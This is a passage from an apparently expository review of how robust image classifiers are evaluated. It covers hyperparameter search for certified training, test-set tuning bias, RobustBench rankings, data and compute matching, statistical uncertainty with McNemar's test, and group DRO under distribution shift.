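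A grid of every combination of settings would be far too large, so Kaulen and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation. The program trains ten networks with random settings and fits a statistical model that predicts clean and certified accuracy from the settings. It then trains the configuration with the largest predicted increase in the area under the front, updates the model, and repeats. For example, if the front has two networks, with clean and certified accuracies of (80, 60) and (70, 64), a network at (75, 63) would add a rectangle of (75 − 70) × (63 − 60) = 15 units. The search also used minimum accuracies, such as 60% clean and 40% certified at 2/255, to avoid networks too inaccurate to be useful.

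Kaulen and colleagues ran three searches of 100 trials for each method on each test, then merged the three resulting fronts. All methods shared ten settings with the same ranges, including the optimiser, the learning rate and the length of each training phase. Each method also had two to four settings of its own. The ranges covered every value that earlier researchers had used and many that they had dismissed.

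Kaulen and colleagues scored certified accuracy with interval and linear bounds during the search, because running a complete verifier on 300 networks per method would have taken too much compute. They then ran the complete verifier α,β-CROWN only on networks on the resulting front, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. When a front had more than five networks, they verified one from each group of near-duplicates.

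The table compares CTBench's networks with similar or better ones from the new fronts. Each pair gives clean and certified accuracy in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, CTBench | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| IBP, new front | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP, CTBench | 67.60 / 57.11 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 28.44 / 22.14 |
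| CROWN-IBP, new front | 76.33 / 60.94 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR, CTBench | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| SABR, new front | 80.15 / 64.44 | 56.06 / 34.26 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
| MTL-IBP, CTBench | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| MTL-IBP, new front | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

CTBench had tried up to 250 configurations per test and still missed large gains. CROWN-IBP, which trains on bounds that are partly linear, gained almost nine points of clean accuracy and four of certified accuracy at 2/255. On Tiny ImageNet, SABR gained more than 11 and six points on the same two measures. MTL-IBP beat SABR on both measures in all three of CTBench's tests, but on the new fronts for 2/255 and Tiny ImageNet, SABR does better at high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP does better at high certified accuracy.

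At 8/255, the older methods, IBP and CROWN-IBP, rejoined SABR and MTL-IBP on the combined front, and they give the strongest guarantees at higher clean accuracies. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at this budget has stalled since the first interval methods. At 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet, the combined front contains only SABR and MTL-IBP, so the newer methods have a real advantage there.

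Much of the improvement came from changing settings that earlier teams had fixed by habit. Later studies had dropped IBP's gradual shift from clean to worst-case loss as unnecessary, but Kaulen and colleagues found that restoring it was crucial for both IBP and CROWN-IBP. Training with a larger budget than the one used for testing also mattered for several methods. Kaulen and colleagues got roughly the published results when they ran the published settings in their own program, so differences in code do not explain the gains.

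The fronts are limited by the fast bounds used in the search, which are an uneven guide to the final result. The rank correlation between the fast and complete scores, computed among the networks on each front, averaged 0.76 but was only 0.33 for MTL-IBP at 2/255. MTL-IBP relies on a strong verifier more than the other methods do at that budget, so the search may have missed some of its best networks. These correlations cover only networks that had already reached a front, and the fast score is probably better at filtering out bad networks than at ranking these.

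The search also trained each configuration only once. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the selected configurations with three seeds, some dominated others, so a few had reached the front by luck. Standard deviations between seeds were as high as 0.5 points, and Kaulen and colleagues treat only differences above 0.5 points as significant. Many of the differences at 8/255 are smaller. There is good evidence that no method has a clear lead at 8/255, but it is too weak to establish which method is best on which part of the front.

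### Choosing settings on the test set

Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test images in their main experiments to match earlier papers, a practice they call "clearly problematic". To measure its effect, they repeated the CIFAR-10 searches, choosing settings on a random fifth of the training images that they had held out, and then verified the chosen networks on the test set. The front tuned on the test set dominated the one tuned on held-out images for all four methods at 2/255, and almost everywhere at 8/255. They conclude that published results substantially overstate how well these methods work on new images.

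The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size is harder to interpret. Holding out a fifth of the data leaves 40,000 training images instead of 50,000, and Kaulen and colleagues don't mention retraining the chosen configurations on the full set, so some of the gap may come from having less data. Luck could also contribute, but we can roughly estimate an upper limit. An accuracy of 64% measured on 10,000 images has a standard error of about half a point. If 300 equally good networks had independent errors, the best would look about 1.4 points too good. The real figure should be lower because networks trained in similar ways fail on many of the same images.

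Rice and colleagues found a much smaller bias when they chose only the stopping epoch. Stopping at the epoch with the highest accuracy on 1,000 held-out training images gave 53.1% accuracy on the test set under attack, while picking the epoch on the test set gave 53.3%. Consecutive epochs produce very similar networks, so luck affects this choice far less than it affects a search over a dozen settings.

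If every method is tuned on the test set with the same number of trials, the bias is roughly equal and the ranking may still be correct. The bias distorts the comparison most when a new method is tuned with 300 trials on the test set and a copied baseline with five.

### What the search costs

At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the search took 237 hours for MTL-IBP and 227 for SABR on one high-end graphics card. Verifying the few networks on their fronts took another 1,311 and 1,585 hours. Reducing the verification limit from 1,000 seconds per image to 100 cut this to 208 and 227 hours, a six- to sevenfold reduction (the paper says more than tenfold). Certified accuracies were somewhat lower, but the configurations on the front stayed mostly the same. Tiny ImageNet required a limit of 250 seconds, and training took most of the time there, about 1,500 hours for each of the two methods.

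Cutting the number of trials did more harm than cutting verification time. Fifty trials per search usually approximated the final front well, but some important improvements appeared only after 75 trials. Kaulen and colleagues therefore advise saving on verification time first. A short verification time limit is enough to choose configurations, and the long one is needed only for the certified accuracies that a paper reports.

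Adversarial training doesn't require computing proofs, but each trial is slow. In *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023) found that it took up to seven times as long as standard training. They tested 19,208 configurations on three combinations of network and dataset, which took about 50,000 hours of GPU time. They also found that settings that work well when training with a one-step attack tend to work well with a many-step attack, so a search can try most configurations with the faster one-step attack. This made their search up to 2.1 times as fast.

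### A tuning protocol

1. State the objective before training anything. It can be a single measure, such as the highest certified accuracy among networks with at least 75% clean accuracy, or a whole front.
2. Give every method the same number of trials and seeds, including the baselines. Count the runs made while inventing the new method, since these are tuning too.
3. Use the same ranges for shared settings, and make them wide enough to include every published value for every method. If the best configuration lies at the edge of a range, widen that range for everyone.
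4. Hold out part of the training data and choose settings, stopping epochs and seeds on that part alone.
5. Score the trials with a cheaper attack or bound than the final one, and use it only to choose among configurations of the same method.
6. Retrain the chosen configurations on all the training data with new seeds, then run the final attack suite or verifier once on the test set.
7. Tune a standard learner in the same way, with clean accuracy as its objective.

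The attack used to select a model should differ from the one used in the final evaluation, because selection overfits to the attack used for scoring. If researchers use AutoAttack to choose the best of 100 networks, the chosen network may be unusually good at resisting AutoAttack in particular, and a final evaluation with AutoAttack can't detect this. But selecting with too weak an attack also leads to bad choices. Pang and colleagues tested a version of adversarial training that uses fewer attack steps in early epochs. It raised clean accuracy from 82.52% to 86.56% and seemed to have almost no drawback, since accuracy under 10-step PGD fell by only 0.4 points. Under AutoAttack, however, accuracy fell by 2.5 points.

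Gradient masking makes tuning by PGD accuracy less reliable, because a masked network scores higher under PGD than an unmasked one. In the TRADES experiments of Li and colleagues, with β = 3 and batches of 128, none of the ten runs at a learning rate of 0.01 produced a masked network, while all ten at 0.05 did. A search that scores models by PGD alone could easily choose the higher rate. Adding a short Square Attack on a few hundred held-out images would expose most of these cases with little extra computation.

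Bounds that are quick to compute need the same care. Interval bounds reverse the order of CTBench's IBP and MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, so a study that used them to choose which methods to verify fully would have discarded the best one.

The standard learner is the easiest to neglect when tuning, because researchers don't expect it to be the most robust. However, its clean accuracy is the baseline for measuring how much accuracy robust training loses, so tuning it badly makes that loss look too small. On Tiny ImageNet, CTBench's standard network had 47.96% clean accuracy and its PGD-trained network had 46.78%, a difference of 1.2 points. CTBench publishes the chosen settings for eight robust methods but not for the standard network. If better tuning raised the standard network's accuracy by two points, the loss from PGD training would be 3.2 points.

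The standard and robust learners should not simply share their settings. Mendes and colleagues trained networks first on clean images and then adversarially, and allowed the learning rate, momentum and batch size to differ between the two phases. In the best configurations, using different settings reduced the error on clean images by 9% on average and the error under attack by 5%, both as a share of the original error. The adversarial phase usually worked best with lower learning rates and smaller batches.

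### Objections

The most serious practical objection to fair evaluation is the amount of computation it requires. Kaulen and colleagues admit that it may restrict research on certified training to groups with large computing clusters, and they suggest concentrating on networks that low-compute verifiers can handle. A small group could instead run fewer tuning trials for its own method. Ten trials each for the new method and the baseline is a fairer test than 100 for the new method and one for the baseline, and takes less computation, but both methods may end up far from their best performance.

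A front can also be produced with far fewer training runs. Kaulen and colleagues took the published settings for MTL-IBP and varied only α, the weight on the interval loss, over 20 values. At 8/255, the resulting front was about as good as the one from 300 trials, but at 2/255 it was somewhat worse in places. Many more groups have the compute for 20 runs than for 300. However, the published settings came from expert tuning, and nobody recorded how much work that took, so the shortcut suits established methods better than a new method or an unfamiliar dataset.

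Giving each method the same number of trials can also be unfair to a method with more settings. If each setting has five sensible values, a method with one setting has five configurations and a method with three has 125. A budget of 100 trials can cover every configuration of the first method but not of the second. In the study by Mendes and colleagues, using separate settings for the two phases multiplied the number of configurations by eight, from 320 to 2,560. The problem was mild in the study by Kaulen and colleagues because their methods had similar numbers of settings, between 12 and 14 each. The same number of trials can also take different amounts of computation. In the same study, the IBP search took 96 hours at 2/255, and IBP could have had about two and a half times as many trials in the time that MTL-IBP needed.

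The fair way to equalize tuning depends on the question. For someone who has to train a network next month, every trial uses time and compute, so a method that needs 500 trials to beat its rival is a worse choice. In that case it is fair to give each method equal trials or equal hours, and to let a method's extra settings put it at a disadvantage. A researcher who asks how good a method can become should keep searching until more trials stop helping, even if one method needs many more than another.

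Publishing the score of every trial serves both. If the trials used random settings, anyone can work out the expected best result of a smaller search. With N scores sorted from lowest to highest, s₁ to s_N, the expected best of n trials is

$$\sum_{k=n}^{N} s_k\,\binom{k-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{N}{n}$$

If three trials scored 50, 51 and 54, the best of two is 51 for one of the three possible pairs and 54 for the other two, so the expected best of two is 53. The formula doesn't apply to Bayesian optimisation, where each trial depends on the earlier ones, but a plot of the best score so far, averaged over several searches, gives similar information. If the curves of two methods cross, the better method depends on how many trials the user can run. If a curve is still rising when the budget runs out, we don't yet know how good that method is.

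## Matching data, model size and compute, and reporting uncertainty

Even with equal tuning, one training method can outperform another because it used more images, a larger network or more computing time. These advantages are hard to distinguish from those of a better training method among the top entries in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking. The five leading entries at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 all build on the training recipe in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023). The recipe applies TRADES to a mixture of CIFAR-10 photographs and images from a diffusion model, a program that learns to generate images resembling its training set.

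| Place | Attacked | Clean | Network | Generated images | Main change to the recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.71 | 93.68 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | Larger network, more images |
| 2 | 73.10 | 93.60 | First-placed network, modified | 300 million | An operation added after training |
| 3 | 71.59 | 93.11 | WideResNet-82-8 | 300 million | Smaller network, more images |
| 4 | 71.07 | 93.27 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | New architecture |
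| 5 | 70.69 | 93.25 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | None |

The numbers in a network's name give its depth and width. Attacked accuracy is the lowest anyone has reported for that network. The entry that led in 2021, at 66.56%, is now eleventh. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the ranking has since slowed and that its newest model dates from 2024.

### Extra and generated images

The same method can score very differently with different training data. A WideResNet-70-16 had 57.14% accuracy under attack when trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and 65.87% when real photographs from outside the dataset were added. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) reached 66.10% with a network of the same size and no outside photographs. They generated extra training images with a diffusion model trained on the same 50,000 images, and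 labelled them with a standard classifier.

The generated images can help even when they don't look real. In another experiment, Gowal and colleagues fitted a simple Gaussian distribution to the pixels of each class and sampled a million extremely blurry pictures from it. Adding these to the training data raised accuracy under attack by 0.93 points, about the gain they expected from TRADES.

Wang and colleagues varied one resource at a time and kept their training method fixed. Other settings differ between the rows of this table, so only the two accuracies within a row are comparable.

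| Resource | From | To | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images | None | 50 million | 54.37 → 64.53 |
| Steps used to generate each image | 5 | 20 | 57.78 → 63.35 |
| Length of training | 400 epochs | 2,400 epochs | 63.69 → 67.31 |
| Batch size | 128 | 2,048 | 63.90 → 65.50 |
| Network | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 | 63.35 → 65.54 |

Four of the five changes gained more than two points, which is more than TRADES gained over ordinary PGD training when both used the same weight decay.

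The benefit of longer training also depends on the amount of data. Without generated images, doubling the training from 400 to 800 epochs lowered accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%, even with early stopping. With 20 million generated images, robust overfitting disappeared and longer training kept improving accuracy. A study that trains every method for 2,400 epochs on only the original photographs is therefore using extra computation that won't improve their accuracy.

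Matching the number of images isn't enough either. In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021), researchers sorted six million generated images into ten equal groups by how easily a trained network could tell them from real ones, then trained the same small network on each group together with the CIFAR-10 photographs. Accuracy under attack was up to four percentage points higher with the group that was hardest to tell from real images than with the easiest.

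RobustBench's extra-data column marks only outside data, so the first, third, fourth and fifth entries count as having none. That is defensible, because their generators were trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. But generating 300 million images takes a second model and a lot of computation, which entries without generated images didn't use.

### Dividing a fixed amount of computation

Network size matters as much as data. With 100 million generated images, Gowal and colleagues' method reached 58.50% on a small 18-layer network, 63.38% on a WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% on a WideResNet-70-16. These three entries now rank 37th, 19th and 12th on RobustBench.

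Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how network size and data work together. They trained eight networks, with between 6 million and 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated images, and fitted the loss with a formula of this form:

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

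Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Better generated images lower B and E. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so doubling the network with fixed compute means halving the data. A very large network trained on too little data wastes compute, because the data term dominates the loss and extra parameters cannot reduce that term. With good images, it is best to increase N and D at about the same rate.

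By this formula, the 70.69% entry's network was too large. Using the same amount of training computation and no new training method, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million on more images and reached 71.59%. Their 73.71% entry used more computation.

The formula also predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, regardless of compute. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best model needed. Extrapolating that far is speculative, but the slow growth within the measured range is well supported.

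### Attacked images that people also misread

Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 test images that the best network misclassified under AutoAttack, to test whether the limit near 90% was real. The people were on average about 25 percentage points less accurate on the attacked images than on the originals. If they had correctly classified every image that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full test set would have been 90.46%.

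Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four people who classified it gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. An attack budget of 8/255 is supposed to be too small to change an image's correct label, but it was apparently large enough to do so for these images.

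Removing the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. The higher score shouldn't be compared with other models' scores, because all 727 images were this network's own failures and removing them could only help it. An attack on another network would produce different images, which would need their own check. Only a few raters judged the images, and all of them worked on the study. Still, the invalid images make up about 7% of the test set, more than twice the percentage-point gap between first and fifth place on RobustBench.

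### Twenty-one methods in one codebase

A benchmark can avoid most of these problems by giving every method the same resources. Pan and Yao did this in *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) for fast adversarial training, which saves computation by using one attack step per image or reusing gradients instead of running a full PGD attack. They reimplemented 19 fast methods and two versions of PGD training in one codebase. On CIFAR-10, every method trained an 18-layer network for 100 epochs with the same optimiser, learning rate, batch size and augmentation. They allowed no outside or generated images, used 1,000 held-out images to choose the stopping epoch, and ran every method with three seeds.

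They excluded generated images partly because very large generated datasets may blur the line between training and test images, a concern from their own earlier work. These are average CIFAR-10 results for six of the methods, in percent:

| Method | Clean | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack | Training time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36 | 55.05 | 50.49 | 7,027 |
| NuAT | 80.98 | 55.33 | 50.10 | 2,937 |
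| LIET | 80.68 | 56.69 | 49.99 | 2,605 |
| GAT | 85.10 | 54.91 | 49.15 | 2,876 |
| PGD without weight averaging | 85.35 | 48.35 | 44.33 | 6,954 |
| SSAT | 84.80 | 52.40 | 38.33 | 2,121 |

Whether the fast methods look like an improvement depends on the baseline. Fifteen of the 19 fast methods scored higher under AutoAttack than plain PGD training, but none scored higher than PGD training with weight averaging, which uses a running average of the network's weights instead of the final ones. Pan and Yao write that every method received weight averaging, but the plain PGD row apparently did not. A paper that used weight averaging for its new method but not for its PGD baseline could report a gain of more than five points that came almost entirely from the averaging.

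The ranking also changed with the attack. PGD training with weight averaging was seventh under 10-step PGD and first under AutoAttack. SSAT was four points ahead of plain PGD training under 10-step PGD and six points behind it under AutoAttack.

NuAT's rank also changed with the dataset. It came second on CIFAR-10 but last on CIFAR-100 (14.41% accuracy under AutoAttack) and Tiny ImageNet (10.20%). Pan and Yao say that the order of the methods is broadly the same on all three datasets, which is true of many methods but clearly not of NuAT.

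Identical settings can still favour some methods. All the methods used a learning rate of 0.1 and strong label smoothing, which trains the network to give less confident answers, and nobody tuned these settings for each method. Pan and Yao, who chose the shared settings, also developed LIET and three other methods in the benchmark. These four were among the top five under 10-step PGD. They may be good methods, but the settings may also have suited them. The code is public, so others can test whether different settings change the ranking.

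### What the standard learner should receive

RobustBench lists a WideResNet-28-10 with standard training at 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% under attack. Almost any robust learner scores above zero under attack, so a large lead there is little evidence of a method's quality. The informative comparison is therefore clean accuracy, which depends heavily on which standard learner the researchers choose.

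Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 RobustBench models with several standard references. The table shows how many points the robust models were behind on average.

| Test | Best standard model | Same or similar architecture | Same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
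| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The first column overstates the accuracy lost to robust training, because the best standard models come from a pool that includes networks pretrained on hundreds of millions of outside images. Matching the architecture removes part of that advantage, but about half of the matches are only approximate. For example, Bunzel uses the accuracy of a WideResNet-40-8 for the much larger WideResNet-70-16. The standard accuracies also come from published papers and model collections, so matched models may have been trained with different data and compute.

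A poor baseline can also make robustness appear not to reduce clean accuracy. Croce and colleagues noted in the RobustBench paper that the best ℓ2 model at the time had higher clean accuracy than their standard model, 95.74% against 94.78%. But the robust model was a WideResNet-70-16 trained with extra data, while the standard model was a much smaller WideResNet-28-10 with no listed extra data. Bunzel's reference accuracy for that smaller architecture is 96.0%, so better standard training alone would have put the standard model ahead.

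Suppose an attacker alters a share q of the inputs and always finds a successful attack if there is one. If the robust learner loses c points of clean accuracy and keeps r points under attack, while the standard learner keeps none, the two make equally many errors when

$$q = \frac{c}{c+r}$$

The first-placed robust model on RobustBench is 1.10 points less accurate on clean inputs than RobustBench's standard model, but it keeps 73.71% accuracy under attack, while the standard model falls to zero. It therefore makes fewer errors once attackers alter 1.5% of the inputs. The best standard model in Bunzel's collection has 99.50% clean accuracy, 5.82 points more than the robust model. Against that baseline, the break-even point is about five times as high, at 7.3%, assuming that model's accuracy also falls to zero under attack.

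In a fair comparison, the standard learner has access to the same photographs, generated images, pretraining, augmentation and network sizes as the robust learner, but doesn't have to use them all. Gowal and colleagues report a common belief that generated images do not help standard training, so the proportion of generated images should be a setting that can go down to zero. Several kinds of augmentation, by contrast, improve standard training but gave Wang and colleagues no gain in robustness, so dropping them for both learners would weaken only the standard one.

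Computation is the hardest resource to match. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that an adversarial training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times the computation of an ordinary step. If both models train for the same number of epochs, the standard model gets about a ninth of the computation. More computation may improve it only a little, but researchers can find out only by training it longer or using a larger network.

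These resources also affect how well a standard model handles image changes that were not optimised to fool it. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models on random noise, masks, image corruptions and changes of style. On average, ten times as much training data was associated with a 3.2% lower rate of successful attacks, and a model ten times as large with a 13.4% lower rate. These are correlations, because the models also differed in other ways. Still, using a small standard model as the baseline against such weak threats would exaggerate the benefit of robust training.

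### Equal compute or equal clean accuracy

Methods can rank differently when compared at equal computation than at equal clean accuracy. In Pan and Yao's results, PGD training with weight averaging beats both NuAT and LIET on clean images and under AutoAttack, so it would win at equal clean accuracy. But it took about two and a half times as long to train. Under a 3,000-second limit, it would have needed to stop early or use a smaller network, and might have lost. The benchmark fixed the number of epochs, so it doesn't test this directly.

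Matching compute is the better rule for someone deciding how to use a compute budget, provided that the budget includes running the model after training. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a network half the size needs only about 10% more training computation to reach the same loss. That extra training would be worthwhile for a company that classifies billions of images, because each prediction would need about half as much computation.

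Comparing methods at equal clean accuracy is a better way to test a claim that one improves robustness, because many methods can trade clean accuracy for accuracy under attack. When Wang and colleagues raised the TRADES weight β from 2 to 5, clean accuracy fell from 92.46% to 91.12% and attacked accuracy rose from 62.32% to 63.35%. Another method that gained one point under attack and lost 1.3 on clean images would have done no better than raising β. Training each method at several values of the parameter that controls this trade-off, as Kaulen and colleagues did with α, shows its attacked accuracy at any given clean accuracy.

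### Three sources of uncertainty

The attack's random seed adds the least uncertainty. AutoAttack starts from random points, but when Croce and colleagues ran it with four seeds on each of four models, the standard deviation of the accuracy was below 0.02 percentage points for every model.

Training seeds matter more, and how much depends on the method. Wang and colleagues trained one network five times and got a mean accuracy of 63.35% under attack, with a standard deviation of 0.12 points. They lacked the resources to repeat their other experiments. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, the ELLE method averaged 32.46% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce those figures, suggesting catastrophic overfitting in one run. If so, none of the three networks had an accuracy close to the average, which is why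 results for unstable methods need to list individual runs.

Certified accuracy can vary even more. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds, and ran a verifier on each with the same 100 images. At a budget of 0.007, the verifier certified 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, although clean accuracy varied by only 0.057 points. Le and Cao list 11 papers that claimed gains of 2 to 10 points in certified robustness without confidence intervals, and conclude that such results are unconvincing.

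That conclusion goes too far. The ten networks were trained with ordinary methods, which don't make proofs easier, and the perturbation budget was far below the 0.1 or 0.3 common in certified training on MNIST. For networks with certified training, Kaulen and colleagues found standard deviations of at most 0.5 points. Gains of several points are large compared with that variation, though leaving out confidence intervals is still a fault.

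The number of test images is the third source. If a network's accuracy is p on n images, a 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on new images of the same kind is about

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 60% accuracy, this gives ±9.6 points with 100 images, ±3.0 with 1,000, ±1.4 with the 5,000 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet, and ±1.0 with 10,000. The interval for Wang and colleagues' network would be about ±0.9, much wider than their variation of 0.12 points between seeds. The two figures differ because all five of their networks were tested on the same images, so the variation between seeds doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of images.

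### A paired test

Two models on the same images share much of that luck, so comparing them image by image is more precise than comparing their separate intervals. Only the images on which they disagree matter. If model A alone is right on b images and model B alone on c, McNemar's test computes

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

and a value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level.

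The fourth and fifth models on RobustBench score 71.07% and 70.69%, a gap of 38 images out of 10,000. If the models disagree on 1,000 images, the fourth-place model is right on 519 of them and the fifth-place model on 481, so z = 38/√1000, or about 1.2. Equally good models would show a gap this large almost a quarter of the time, so the result is too weak to rank the two models or to show that the new architecture helped. The gap would be significant at the 5% level only if they disagreed on about 376 images or fewer.

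| Comparison, attacked accuracy | Gap in images | z with 1,000 disagreements | Most disagreements for significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71.07 and 70.69 | 38 | 1.2 | 376 |
| 71.59 and 71.07 | 52 | 1.6 | 703 |
| 73.71 and 73.10 | 61 | 1.9 | 968 |
| 71.59 and 70.69 | 90 | 2.8 | 2,108 |
| 73.71 and 71.59 | 212 | 6.7 | Any number |

A gap of two points on 10,000 images is always significant, since the models can disagree on at most 10,000 images. A gap of 1.4 points is usually significant too. Two models that were each 60% accurate and made their errors independently would disagree on 4,800 images, and real models tend to disagree on fewer because they make errors on many of the same images.

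The 8.7-point gain from outside photographs meets this standard, as do the gains from generated images, longer training and larger networks in Wang and colleagues' experiments. TRADES' 1.64-point lead over PGD training at equal weight decay probably meets it too, but only as a difference between two particular networks. SABR's 18-image lead over PGD training at 8/255 would meet it only if the two networks disagreed on no more than 84 images, which is very unlikely for networks trained so differently.

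To show which method is better, researchers have to compare several runs of each, because a paired test on one network per method doesn't account for the different networks that new seeds would produce. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, PGD training with weight averaging led NuAT by 0.39 points, which is just significant at the 5% level with three runs each. But this was one of many possible comparisons among 21 methods, and some of those will reach significance by chance. On Tiny ImageNet, LIET's lead of 0.11 points over PGD training with weight averaging is well within the variation between seeds.

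No statistical test corrects for a weak attack. Under AutoAttack alone, RobustBench's second-placed model scored 75.28%, 157 images ahead of the model now in first place. If the two models had disagreed on 1,000 images, z would have been 5.0. An attack adapted to the second-placed model's added operation then lowered its score to 73.10%, below that of the first-placed model. Adding the same operation to a CIFAR-100 model gave 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% under the adapted attack, just below the unmodified model's 42.66%.

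## Shifted data and poisoned training sets

Even when nobody edits its test images, a model can fail because the data it is used on differs from its training data, or because someone tampered with the training data. Researchers have built robust learners for both problems. The standard learner compares much better with robust ones here than it does on adversarial examples, where its accuracy usually falls to about zero. Under natural shift, it often performs as well as the methods designed to improve on it.

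### Worst-group accuracy and group DRO

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and bird type and background together define four groups. The largest group has 3,498 of the 4,795 training images, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56. Because the background usually matches the bird, a model can classify most images correctly from the background alone. A standard learner classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in its worst group.

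That second figure is the worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy a model has on any group. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains for it by minimising the average loss of the worst group:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

Here P_g is the distribution of examples in group g. An equivalent form, which Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, use as their starting point, takes the maximum over all ways of weighting the groups:

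$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$$

The weights q_g are non-negative and add up to 1, and L_g is the average loss in group g. A weighted average is never larger than its largest term, so the worst weighting puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. Reducing that group's loss therefore limits the model's average loss however the groups' proportions change. In training, the program multiplies each weight by exp(ηL_g), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. With two equally weighted groups, losses of 0.2 and 1.2, and η = 0.1, the second group's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.525.

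This maximum is far easier to compute than the one over altered images, since there are only a few groups. Evaluators can also measure worst-group accuracy directly, without attacks or proofs. The main statistical uncertainty comes from the size of the smallest groups. If a group has 100 test images and the model classifies 85% of them correctly, the 95% confidence interval is about ±7 points, however many images the other groups have.

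### A lead that shrinks with tuning

Group DRO did not work well with ordinary settings. Large networks fit every training image, so the training loss is close to zero in every group, and group DRO and standard training have the same solution. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities and blond men are rare, both methods had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. Group DRO did better than standard training only when Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early or greatly increased the penalty on large weights.

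Early stopping made the standard learner much worse on the rare groups, so the size of group DRO's lead depends on which standard learner it is compared with. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) later tried 50 random configurations of each method in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, and chose the settings and stopping epoch by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table gives group DRO's lead in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points. In MultiNLI, a language task, the model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are a misleading clue.

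| Comparison | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods stopped early, 2019 | 79.3 | 63.3 | 11.7 |
| Each method at its best 2019 setting | 26.0 | 47.2 | 11.7 |
| Each method tuned over 50 configurations, 2021 | 1.6 | 7.2 | 10.4 |

Tuning the standard learner removes most of group DRO's lead on the two image tasks but hardly changes it on MultiNLI, so group DRO has a real advantage there.

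Idrissi and colleagues also tested an even simpler method, which discards data until every group is as small as the smallest and then trains a standard learner on what remains. On Waterbirds this left 224 images, less than 5% of the training set, but worst-group accuracy was 89.1%, the highest of the seven methods they tested. The networks had already learned general visual features from ImageNet. Across four datasets the method averaged 78.8%, compared with 80.5% for group DRO and 73.5% for a standard learner trained on all the data. Without MultiNLI, its average would have been almost a percentage point higher than group DRO's. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that balancing does badly on MultiNLI because the misleading words occur in only a small part of the data, so removing that clue doesn't make up for the lost examples.

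All these scores depend on validation data with group labels. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for the standard learner and 14.9 for group DRO. Using group labels for selection therefore improved worst-group accuracy by about twice group DRO's seven-point lead. Group DRO would lead by 22.6 points if it alone had these labels for selection, while the standard learner would lead by 7.9 if it alone had them.

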